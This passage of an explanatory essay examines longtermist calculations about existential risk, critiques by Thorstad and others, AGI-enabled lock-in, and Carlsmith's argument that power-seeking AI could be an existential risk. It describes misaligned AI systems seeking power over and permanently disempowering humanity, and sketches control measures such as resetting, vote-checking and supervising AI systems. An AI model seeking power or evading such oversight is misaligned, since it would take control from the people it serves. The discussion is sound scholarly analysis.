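A second paper by Thorstad, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), applies similar reasoning to other people's published calculations. The journal *Ethics* published a version in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

Bostrom estimates that Earth could support 10¹⁶ lives over a billion years, and concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). Thorstad objects that this works only for cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point during the billion years. People today can mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps a few after it.

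A small change in cumulative risk may require a huge change in the risk per century. A billion years is 10 million centuries. At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, the chance of surviving them all is 0.8 to the power of 10 million, which has more than 969,000 zeros after the decimal point. Eliminating this century's risk would hardly change that. For the chance of survival to reach even 10⁻⁸, the risk in each century would have to be about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). This is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many longtermists estimate for this century, and every later generation would have to keep it that low.

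How much this weakens Bostrom's argument again depends on later risk. Suppose a civilisation that survives this century has a 10 per cent chance of lasting the full billion years. Cutting this century's risk by only a ten-millionth (10⁻⁷) would then cut cumulative risk by 10⁻⁸, as Bostrom's calculation requires. His figure is therefore about right if the danger is temporary, but misleading if it is permanent.

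Thorstad's other complaint is that many calculations ignore background risk, meaning all the catastrophes an action does nothing to prevent. In his example, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimate the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent. They assume that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Using one of their three methods of estimating the risk, each year of life saved costs between $18 and $50. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. For comparison, he estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

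The same example shows how much Thorstad's correction depends on the assumption that the danger is permanent. If total risk fell to 0.01 per cent per century after this century, humanity would survive on average about 6,300 of the 10,000 centuries that Millett and Snyder-Beattie allow. By Thorstad's method, reducing risk for one century would then cost between about $28 and $79 per year of life, less than the health charities' cost.

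The value of controlling AI depends on background risk, because controlling AI wouldn't by itself prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Suppose AI carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction this century and other dangers carry another 10 per cent in every century. Cutting this century's AI risk from 10 to 9 per cent is worth 0.05v if the AI danger continues for ever. If the AI danger ends with this century, the cut is still worth only 0.1v, because the other dangers will probably cause extinction within a thousand years or so. If the other dangers amount to only 0.1 per cent per century in that case, the cut is worth 10v. Controlling AI therefore has a large long-run value only if the other risks are also small, or if AI under human control would reduce them.

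Thorstad also criticises estimates that assume humanity will fill all the space available to it. Fertility has fallen below the replacement rate in most developed countries. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at 1.66 births per woman, only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no extinction risk. If 10 billion people make up a century's worth of value, the entire future would be worth at most 3v. If this century's risk is 20 per cent, cutting it by a tenth would gain at most 0.06v, however safe humanity became afterwards.

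This objection is weaker for futures with digital minds. Thorstad grants that digital populations designed to value expansion may be much more likely than humans to fill the available space. He suggests that people who value very large populations might therefore want to focus on digital minds, even if this is somewhat worse for humans. For such people, making the future large may matter as much as preventing extinction.

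### Uncertainty about later risk

Several replies to Thorstad rely on the fact that nobody knows what the risk will be in a thousand years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the 0.1 per cent annual chance of extinction used in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. According to the essay, the first figure is plausible but the second is far too pessimistic.

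The essay's explanation is that some dangers recur and others may not. An asteroid could strike in any century, so the chance of being hit accumulates, whereas advanced AI may be a transition that humanity has to survive only once. Superintelligent AI might also turn out to be impossible, in which case later generations would face no risk from it. If a benign superintelligent system had no rivals, it might remove the other dangers too. The essay acknowledges that some risk could persist after the transition, and puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent.

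Even a modest probability like that has a large effect. For example, the action worth frv/q might cut a 20 per cent risk this century by a tenth. If later risk has a 10 per cent chance of being 0.01 per cent per century and a 90 per cent chance of staying at 20 per cent, the gain is 200v in the safe case and 0.1v in the dangerous one, so the expected value is about 20v. Averaging the two risks first would give 18 per cent per century and a gain of only 0.11v, which is about 180 times too small because nearly all the expected value comes from the case where later risk is low.

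The same thing happens with estimates of present risk. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom the essay cites, thinks the Stern Review's figure of 0.1 per cent a year is at least ten times too high. If that rate and a rate of 0.01 per cent are equally likely, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 per cent, whereas using the average of the two rates would give 0.4 per cent.

In the comments, a reader asked why the chance of lasting safety should be 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50. The essay's author called it a subjective judgement and said only that 0.5 per cent seemed too low. With the numbers above, the action is worth 1.1v if the chance is 0.5 per cent and 100v if it is 50 per cent. So uncertainty means that high present risk doesn't imply low value, but it doesn't establish a particular value. Thorstad would presumably ask for evidence that lasting safety is even 5 per cent likely.

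Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, also rejects Thorstad's conclusion, citing the figure of 10⁵² future lives. A number that large can stay large after many corrections. Thorstad's own recalculation of the Milky Way scenario, with a 20 per cent risk per century, reduces the expected number of lives from 10³⁶ to 4 × 10²⁵. But he generously assumes that the galaxy is full of people from the start. If settlement takes thousands of centuries and the risk never falls, almost none of those people will exist. A huge possible population therefore strengthens the argument only if humanity has a reasonable chance of surviving to reach it. When the chance of lasting safety is very small and the population very large, the argument depends on how much weight tiny probabilities deserve.

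### More realistic paths of risk

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the model so that risk and value can follow almost any path. It works in years instead of centuries and varies an action's persistence, which is how long the action keeps reducing risk.

In one example, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and the risk of extinction is 20 per cent spread evenly over the next century, then 0.01 per cent a year. An action that halves the risk for five years raises the value of the future from about 5,117 years like the present one to about 5,145, a gain of 28.6 years. If the first century's annual risk continued for ever, the action would add only about 2.5 years.

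Muñoz Morán then compares many combinations for an action that reduces risk by one ten-thousandth of its level. The table shows some of the results when the action reduces risk for five years. Value is measured in years at today's level. "Growth to a ceiling" means value rises steeply and then levels off.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Growth to a ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
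| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |
| One dangerous period | 0.009 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |

For the same action, the largest figure is about 100 million times the smallest. Low later risk and growing value also reinforce each other. Going from constant risk to one dangerous period multiplies the result by about 18 if value is constant, and by about 160,000 if value grows cubically. In the last column, however, even constant risk gives 180 years, because growth comes early enough for humanity to benefit before extinction becomes likely. People who expect AI to make the world vastly richer within decades have something like this in mind, and on their view control may be very valuable even if humanity never becomes especially safe.

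A second dangerous period reduces the value by only about a fifth. This is roughly what one would expect if that period carried a 20 per cent risk of extinction, since humanity would have an 80 per cent chance of surviving it. The case for controlling AI therefore still holds if humanity faces another serious danger or two separated by long safe periods, but not if a danger returns every century.

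Persistence has a more limited effect. With one dangerous period and constant value, an action that works for 50 years is worth ten times as much as one that works for five. Extending it to 500 years only a little more than doubles the value, because most of the extra years fall after the danger has passed. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions work for more than 50 years, because political and technological changes weaken them and someone else might have done the same thing a few years later.

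### What grows with the length of the future

Extinction is only one way people today could change the long run. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of the world at each moment as a curve over time, so the total value of the future is the area under the curve. If the future lasts τ years and has an average value of v̄ per year, its total value is v̄τ. An action's value is the difference between the area with and without it. Ord gives later value full weight and assumes that value adds up across time, which rules out a ceiling on the total number of lives that matter.

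Ord calls a change an advancement if it makes everything good happen a little earlier, say by δt years, without changing when humanity ends. Humanity then skips δt years at today's level of value, v₀, and gains δt years at the final level, v_τ, so the advancement is worth about (v_τ − v₀)δt. The length of the future doesn't appear in this formula, even though the advancement permanently shifts the path of value over time.

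A speed-up makes progress permanently faster by a factor γ, so its lead over the original course keeps growing. It is worth about (v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ, which does depend on the length of the future. A gain adds a fixed amount of value, δv, to every year, so it is worth δv × τ. An enhancement raises the value of every year by the same proportion. Reducing extinction risk by some probability is worth that probability times the value of the whole future.

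The columns use made-up numbers to show the differences. The first two describe futures of a million and a billion years, in which a year is worth 1 today, 8 on average and 10 at the end. The third describes a future of a million years whose average and final values are ten times as high.

| Change | A million years | A billion years | A million much better years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advancement of one year | 9 | 9 | 99 |
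| Speed-up of 1% | 19,800 | 19.8 million | 198,000 |
| Gain of 0.1 per year | 100,000 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | 80,000 | 80 million | 800,000 |
| Extinction risk one point lower | 80,000 | 80 million | 800,000 |

Reducing extinction risk is worth more if the future is longer or better. This is consistent with Thorstad's finding that the gain is only fv, because the table takes the length of the future as given, while his model derives the expected length from the risk. At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, surviving this century is worth only 5v, so the reduction in risk is multiplied by only 5v. If the risk later falls to 0.01 per cent per century, the expected length is about a million years.

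Ord's distinction matters for the choice between building advanced AI quickly and building it safely. A technology may look like a speed-up but be an advancement, if someone would have developed it later anyway. Farming, for example, began independently in at least five parts of the world. If the same is true of AI, building it ten years sooner adds about 90 units of value in the million-year future, and a ten-year delay loses about the same amount. Lowering extinction risk by one percentage point adds 80,000 units, so the delay would make up for this loss if it lowered the risk by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

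Advancing progress can do harm if it also brings forward the end of humanity. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives the example of a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery. Reaching that technology a year earlier shortens humanity's future by a year. In Ord's formula, the advancement is worth about −v₀δt, where v₀ is today's level of value per year and δt is the length of the advancement. Delaying the technology by a year would instead add a year of value at today's level. Ord notes that this could change if advancing progress also let humanity skip some of the risk it would otherwise face.

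The same framework applies if humanity loses control of AI but survives. Suppose takeover reduces the value of each year from 8 units to 4. If the reduction is permanent, the total loss is 4 million units over a million years and 4 billion over a billion years. If people regain control after 500 years and the world returns to its earlier course, the total loss is 2,000 units over either period.

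## Would the effects of choices about AI last?

Most attempts to determine the distant future have failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and Spanish conquistadors and their local allies brought down the Aztec empire after about a century. Many people therefore expect the effects of today's choices to "wash out", so that nobody can predict whether they will make the very distant future better or worse. They usually make an exception for extinction, because nobody would be left to reverse it.

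Losing control of AI doesn't clearly fall under that exception. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that AI systems which disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. Their takeover would matter in a million years only if that civilisation were still worse than the one people would have built. People who feel able to judge this, but think it hopeless to say whether American or Chinese dominance would be better in the long run, need to explain the difference. They might answer that human-run futures resemble each other far more than they resemble AI-run ones, but MacAskill thinks human-run futures also vary dramatically in value. Either way, the long-run case for preventing takeover depends on a lasting effect other than an empty universe.

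### Why influence usually fades

MacAskill's essay builds on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which examines why past governments fell or changed direction and whether the same causes would still operate once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

| Cause of change | Example | Why AGI might remove it |
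|---|---|---|
| Pressure from abroad | An American fleet's visit in 1853 pushed Japan to take up firearms again | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people ageing |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Major inventions would eventually run out |
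| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or stand aside | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and police |

The evidence about ageing is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If most dictators fall for other reasons, ending ageing wouldn't by itself keep them in power much longer.

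MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. Constant change so far doesn't show that change will continue. If a society had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a state it would never leave, it would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years. That reasoning only works if such states exist, and *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make them possible.

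### How an institution could last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a sharp drop in uncertainty about the long-run form of some feature of society. If nobody can tell today whether the world will end up democratic, but a well-informed observer in 2060 would put the chance at 99 per cent, then democracy has become locked in, even if much else, such as laws and parties, keeps changing.

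A world government that wanted its constitution to hold for a million years would first have to preserve what the constitution means. Writing preserves an author's words but not their judgement, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas that new technology has created. A stored mind could answer such questions, such as an emulation of one of the founders or an AI system that had discussed many hard cases with the founders.

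Digital storage can also stop copying errors from building up. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001 per cent. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage.

These figures assume that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys everything on it at once. The institution would therefore keep copies of its data, AI systems and essential equipment all over the Earth, and replace any that it lost. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy it. Asteroids and supervolcanoes can do worldwide harm, mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, but AI systems running on nuclear power could keep working until the dust cleared.

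The argument also assumes that aligned AI systems could carry out the constitution's aims, since human officials have ambitions of their own. The paper acknowledges that nobody knew how to align such systems when it was written, but argues that lock-in requires only an easier version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and a government without rivals could use slow and expensive ways of checking them. If alignment fails, the paper predicts that misaligned AI will end up in charge, so failure probably wouldn't return the world to ordinary human politics.

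Aligned systems might still drift, because they have to learn about the world to act in it, and learning could change their goals. When a hard case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, give it only the facts it needed and ask for a ruling. MacAskill likens this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The institution could also give several copies the evidence in different orders and have them vote. It could use systems that had learned little to supervise those that had learned more, and frequently reset systems to a tested state. If AI systems have morally important interests, some of this testing and resetting might be seriously wrong, but that wouldn't stop an unscrupulous government.

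Finally, the institution needs enough power to deter or defeat any rival. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It would have to stop anyone from building weapms of mass destruction, raising a competing force, or escaping into space to raise one there. At the extreme, it could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and they expect a society with AGI to be rich enough to afford such surveillance. They suspect far less surveillance would be enough. They are unsure whether a highly centralised world would be more vulnerable to hacking.

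They conclude that an institution with these advantages could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to give up growth and new ideas could avoid much of what makes values change. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They consider the arguments about storage and dominance solid but are less certain of those about alignment and drift.

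These claims are about what people could build, and *AGI and Lock-in* only briefly discusses whether anyone would. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky had called lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century. He described his treatment of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies many of the missing details, but its main evidence is still reasoning about systems that nobody has built.

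### Which events might have lasting effects

MacAskill makes the stronger claim that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have lasting effects. Answering the wash-out objection requires an event that could easily have gone differently and whose effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence. We must also be able to tell whether those effects make the future better or worse.

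One such event is the arrival of people or digital minds who never die. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Another is the ability to design new minds. A dictator who could create loyal citizens wouldn't need secret police. Even without a dictator, a society might design all its descendants to share its moral views, and so lose whatever moral progress comes from new generations who see things differently. People might also edit their own minds, for instance so that no evidence could weaken their religious faith or party loyalty.

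Political conditions could make these effects last longer. A single dominant power would have no rivals to push it to change. If territory is much easier to defend than to conquer, several powers could also each keep what they start with. MacAskill thinks star systems may be this easy to defend. Whoever claimed or bought them first could then hold them indefinitely, and even if the owners later traded them, the result would depend heavily on the initial division.

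A government could last a million years without planning that far ahead at the outset. If it is secure for 10 years, it might use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling, 17 of them add up to more than a million years. But the government has to survive every period. If it has a 90 per cent chance each time, its chance of surviving all 17 is only about 17 per cent. That chance is higher if the government becomes more secure as it goes along.

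Rulers would have strong reasons to try to keep their power. Power helps them promote whatever they value, and a ruler who expects to live indefinitely also has a selfish reason to keep it. The opportunity might come soon. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a rapidly increasing rate, starts within ten years at over one in three. Many of the technologies that make lasting influence possible would then arrive in quick succession.

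MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. For example, if the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even chances, variance would fall by a third if events this century moved the chance of an excellent future from 50 per cent to either 79 or 21 per cent. On his estimate, about two-thirds of the variance would remain after 2100. The estimate is a personal judgement, not derived from a model.

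Predictability is probably the hardest condition to meet. An effect that is equally likely to be good or bad adds nothing to expected value, however long it lasts. MacAskill expects dictatorship to be bad because people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths, and they needn't listen to criticism. He leaves open whether a permanent balance of power would be good or bad.

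### Would AI end the time of perils?

Controlling AI has far more long-run value if existential risk is very low afterwards. *AGI and Lock-in* is also relevant here, because an institution that could protect humanity for a million years would end the time of perils. For the institution to have an even chance of lasting that long, its average risk of collapse could be no more than about 0.007 per cent per century, slightly lower than the 0.01 per cent in the most favourable of Thorstad's cases.

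There is a fairly direct argument that well-controlled superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make humanity that safe. It could police a worldwide ban on engineered diseases and stop anyone from building a misaligned rival. It could also enforce treaties between governments that don't trust each other, if each could inspect the systems enforcing them. Natural disasters would be a minor problem for a civilisation with such technology.

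Controlling AI wouldn't achieve this by itself. If fifty governments and companies each had superintelligent AI that obeyed them, any one of them could order its AI to design a weapon. The argument therefore requires either one dominant power or agreements that nobody can break.

*High risk, low reward* sets the argument from AI aside, so Thorstad's criticisms of other reasons to expect safety don't refute it, but they do show what its defenders have to explain. If new technology is the main source of risk, one might expect more powerful technology to raise that risk further. Risk would also have to fall 2,000-fold, from 20 to 0.01 per cent per century.

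Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom could have so large an effect. Bostrom suggested that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, and Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience. Thorstad accepts that prejudice may decline, and that some governments already have commissioners or assemblies to represent future people. But he thinks voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are. AI might partly solve this problem by keeping a ban on dangerous weapons in force after voters had lost interest in it. Some generation would still have to care enough to set up the ban and bind later generations to it.

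In Aschenbrenner's economic model, where richer societies spend more on safety, risk is proportional to

C^ε / H^β

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and ε and β set how strongly each affects risk. With ε and β both equal to 1, doubling C and quadrupling H would halve the risk. Thorstad objects that safety research can itself be dangerous. Leading writers on existential risk oppose research into deflecting asteroids, because people could use the same technology to steer one towards the Earth. Safety is also a global public good. Each country receives only part of the benefit, so each would prefer the others to pay.

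Advanced AI could help with the problem of who pays by enforcing an agreement to share the cost. It doesn't obviously make safety research less dangerous, since a system that could design a vaccine for any disease could probably design new diseases too. Whether AI would end the time of perils therefore depends heavily on who controls it and whether they can stop everyone else from misusing it. A government that could do that might keep humanity safe from every other danger, but if its values were bad enough, the government itself could be an existential catastrophe.

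### Would spreading into space help?

Living on many planets would protect humanity from natural disasters, but as Thorstad argues, it would do little about the main dangers. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change over the next century at only one in a thousand. He attributes much of the remaining existential risk to engineered diseases and misaligned AI, which could travel between planets.

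If ten settlements each have a 10 per cent chance of perishing in a given century, and the causes are independent, the chance of losing all ten in that century is one in ten billion. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a hostile AI system reaches and destroys every settlement, the chance of losing all ten rises to about 1 per cent, and adding more settlements would barely reduce it.

The astronomer Ćirković notes that if nothing can travel faster than light, settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading towards them. Thorstad replies that humanity won't spread that widely for many millennia, so this protection would come too late to make the time of perils short.

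AI could bring that date forward. MacAskill thinks widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. Small spacecraft could travel at close to the speed of light and reach the nearest stars in a few years. Each could carry an AI system and tiny robots that would build industry on arrival. Sending them to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. But a misaligned AI system could use the same spacecraft to pursue the settlers.

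Independent settlements would also make it harder for a single institution to keep everyone safe. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a dominant institution might have to prevent unauthorised departures or settle the available territory first, because people who escaped could build a rival. Thorstad cites writers who believe that space settlement would increase existential risk, for example by contributing to wars. Spreading out would make people safer and preserve the original division of territory if defence is easier than attack, but would do little to achieve either if attack is easier.

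### What could break a lock-in

If no institution becomes dominant, competition is the most obvious threat to lasting effects. Groups that put everything into growth and war might displace the rest, leaving survivors with much the same values whatever people chose at the beginning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could weaken this pressure. A humane power can see its need for growth and weapons as clearly as a ruthless one, and its AI systems might pursue them equally well. This argument is less convincing where humane values put a power at a disadvantage. For example, a power that refused to mistreat its digital workers might fall behind one that was willing to.

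Rivals might instead sign a permanent treaty and have AI systems enforce it. MacAskill says they would need a way to verify that all police and military AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty. He thinks future advances in understanding how AI systems work would make this possible, at least in principle.

Over millions of years, even very slow drift would matter. If an institution has a one in 10,000 chance each year of permanently changing its values, it has a 37 per cent chance of keeping them for 10,000 years, and practically no chance of keeping them for a million. Voting among copies of an AI protects only against random changes, so it wouldn't help if a persuasive argument changed every copy's mind in the same way. An institution could shield its systems from such arguments, or even halt philosophy, but many founders would find that unacceptable.

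New technology could also give a dominant institution's enemies an advantage. The institution might avoid this by restricting research, and might even have to ban AI systems better than its own if they were harder to keep loyal. But stagnation would eventually be dangerous too, because the Sun is likely to make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life within one or two billion years, and an institution that gave up research too early might be unable to leave.

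The institution couldn't guard against an alien civilisation that was already stronger when they met. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which the first meeting is probably billions of years away, so aliens are much less of a threat to a lock-in lasting millions of years than to one lasting trillions. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will leave only a few dozen nearby galaxies within reach. An institution that controlled those galaxies by then would never meet outsiders again.

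### Effects that would have happened anyway

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* distinguishes persistence, how long a state of affairs lasts once someone brings it about, from contingency, whether it would have come about anyway. An effect can therefore last and still make almost no difference. Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, lists persistence and contingency alongside significance, the average value that the state of affairs adds.

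Suppose that in 2040 one country programs its law-enforcement AI systems to prevent anyone from torturing digital minds, and the rule spreads worldwide and lasts a million years. If other countries would have introduced the same rule in 2060, acting first gained only 20 years of protection. If there was instead a 30 per cent chance that no other country would ever have introduced it, acting first gained about 300,000 years on average (0.3 × 1,000,000 + 0.7 × 20). The rule is equally persistent in both cases, but in the second it is much more contingent on the first country's choice.

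Finnveden and colleagues grant that the future may not be very contingent. Most people might reach similar conclusions about what is good after enough reflection, or very few might choose to build an institution they couldn't later change. If there are moral truths that any sufficiently thoughtful mind would discover, even AI systems with very different goals might come to behave alike. Human-run and AI-run futures could then converge, and the only harm from losing control would be whatever value was lost before they converged.

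Extra alignment research adds little if AI companies would have solved alignment in time without it, however long the benefits last. If people are bound to lose control of AI eventually, keeping it through this century only postpones the loss. The delay could still be long. For example, if the chance of losing control were 1 per cent in each later century, people who still had it in 2100 would keep it for about another 10,000 years on average.

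## Is the argument that advanced AI is an existential risk sound?

The best-known detailed argument that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who first circulated it in 2021. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), splits the argument into premises and gives a probability for each. He argues that people may build capable AI systems with goals nobody intended, and that some of these systems may permanently take power from humanity. His argument relies less than some earlier ones on AI rapidly improving itself, or on one company or government coming to dominate the world.

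All six premises concern the period up to 2070. The table gives his 2021 estimates, and the last column shows their running product.

| Premise | Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Possibility | People can build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
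| Power-seeking | Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith first estimated the overall risk at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. These figures are one careful person's opinion from before today's AI systems existed, so they are more useful for showing how the argument works than for estimating the present risk.

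### Multiplying the steps

Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. Otherwise, multiplying them could give the wrong answer. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is very hard, and AI systems will seek power if and only if it is. Each claim then has a 50 per cent chance of being true. Multiplying the two gives 25 per cent, but the chance that both are true is 50 per cent.

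Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI takeover, objects more generally to arguments of this kind, which he says commit the "multiple-stage fallacy". People rarely give any claim a probability above 80 or 90 per cent, so they can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. If six steps each have a true probability of 95 per cent, the conclusion has a probability of 74 per cent. Someone who cautiously puts each step at 80 per cent will get 26 per cent, or 11 per cent if there are ten steps.

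One can also estimate the risk by breaking survival, rather than catastrophe, into parts. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that a good outcome, rather than a catastrophe, needs many things to go right. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity might survive: technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, alignment succeeds, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is about 6 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance, it is about 41 per cent.

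Neither way of splitting the question is neutral, so it makes sense to try both and see whether the answers agree. Carlsmith's product of probabilities covers only one route to catastrophe, and a premise that hasn't come true by 2070 might still do so in 2080.

Some critics object to putting numbers on the risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) calls this use of mathematics in moral and political argument false precision. The psychologist Steven Pinker has dismissed such estimates as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). The difference between 5 and 6 per cent means nothing here, but the numbers show where people disagree. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1 per cent must give at least one of Carlsmith's premises a much lower probability than he does, and can say which.

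### Could AI become powerful enough?

The first premise is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) attributes this standard for advanced capability to Carlsmith.

Pinker (2026) doubts that the idea behind the argument makes sense. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, he declines the psychiatrist and blogger's challenge to a public debate but maintains that most of the doomsday scenarios are "preposterous". He first objects that they treat intelligence as an amount of power that can be extrapolated from animals to people and on to an all-knowing machine. A real intelligent system, he says, is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only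 by observation and experiment.

Alexander answered in an open letter of his own. He says that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect progress to stop just before AI reaches the human level. He also cites research in which a single general factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on any benchmark. AI may remain worse than people at some tasks for a while, but if it keeps improving, it should eventually overtake them at those too. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 parody "proof" that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

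Alexander's argument about the word "intelligence" is stronger than Pinker's. AI could surpass people at most of the tasks that matter even if no single scale measures all of them. But benchmark scores aren't evidence against Pinker's point about experiments, because a system might understand biology better than any scientist and still have to wait three weeks for cells to grow.

How much such delays matter is a central question in the debate about the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that defenders of the hypothesis assume a rate of growth they haven't justified. Ideas tend to get harder to find, and he cites evidence that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.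 The slowest part of the process can also hold back progress, and physical resources are limited. Even rapid growth in computing power might bring only steady growth in intelligence.

Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months, and every doubling lets AI do research twice as fast. If each new doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the doublings take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, and in principle infinitely many of them fit into four years. If each requires three times as much research, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. Even in the faster case, if six months of every doubling goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times as capable, take nearly seven years.

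The chip example can support either side. Chips kept improving for decades, even as ideas became harder to find, because companies kept hiring researchers. If AI could do the research, companies could increase the number of researchers much faster by running more copies. Whether this would be enough depends on how quickly the problems get harder and how much the need for experiments slows progress. Neither side can settle these questions from first principles.

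The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on what happens after a system leaves the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained only modestly from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies and governments will likewise need time to learn what AI can do reliably, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and they think people can limit AI's power without stopping its capability from growing.

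Alexander replied to them in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Many professionals began using chatbots within a couple of years, often without waiting for their employers to reorganise. More importantly, an AI company can use its own systems for AI research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt them. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore limit AI's economic effects more than its abilities.

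Carlsmith's first premise could be true even if most of these objections are right, since it allows almost half a century and doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Slow progress would still make the later premises less likely, because people would have more time to notice and correct problems. Some critics accept that AI could be highly capable without accepting the conclusion. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk interviews Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer who has suggested that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist, yet puts extinction by AI in the same class as an alien landing. Raising Carlsmith's first two probabilities to 95 per cent each and leaving the rest unchanged would increase his total only from about 5 to 9 per cent.

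### Would people build it?

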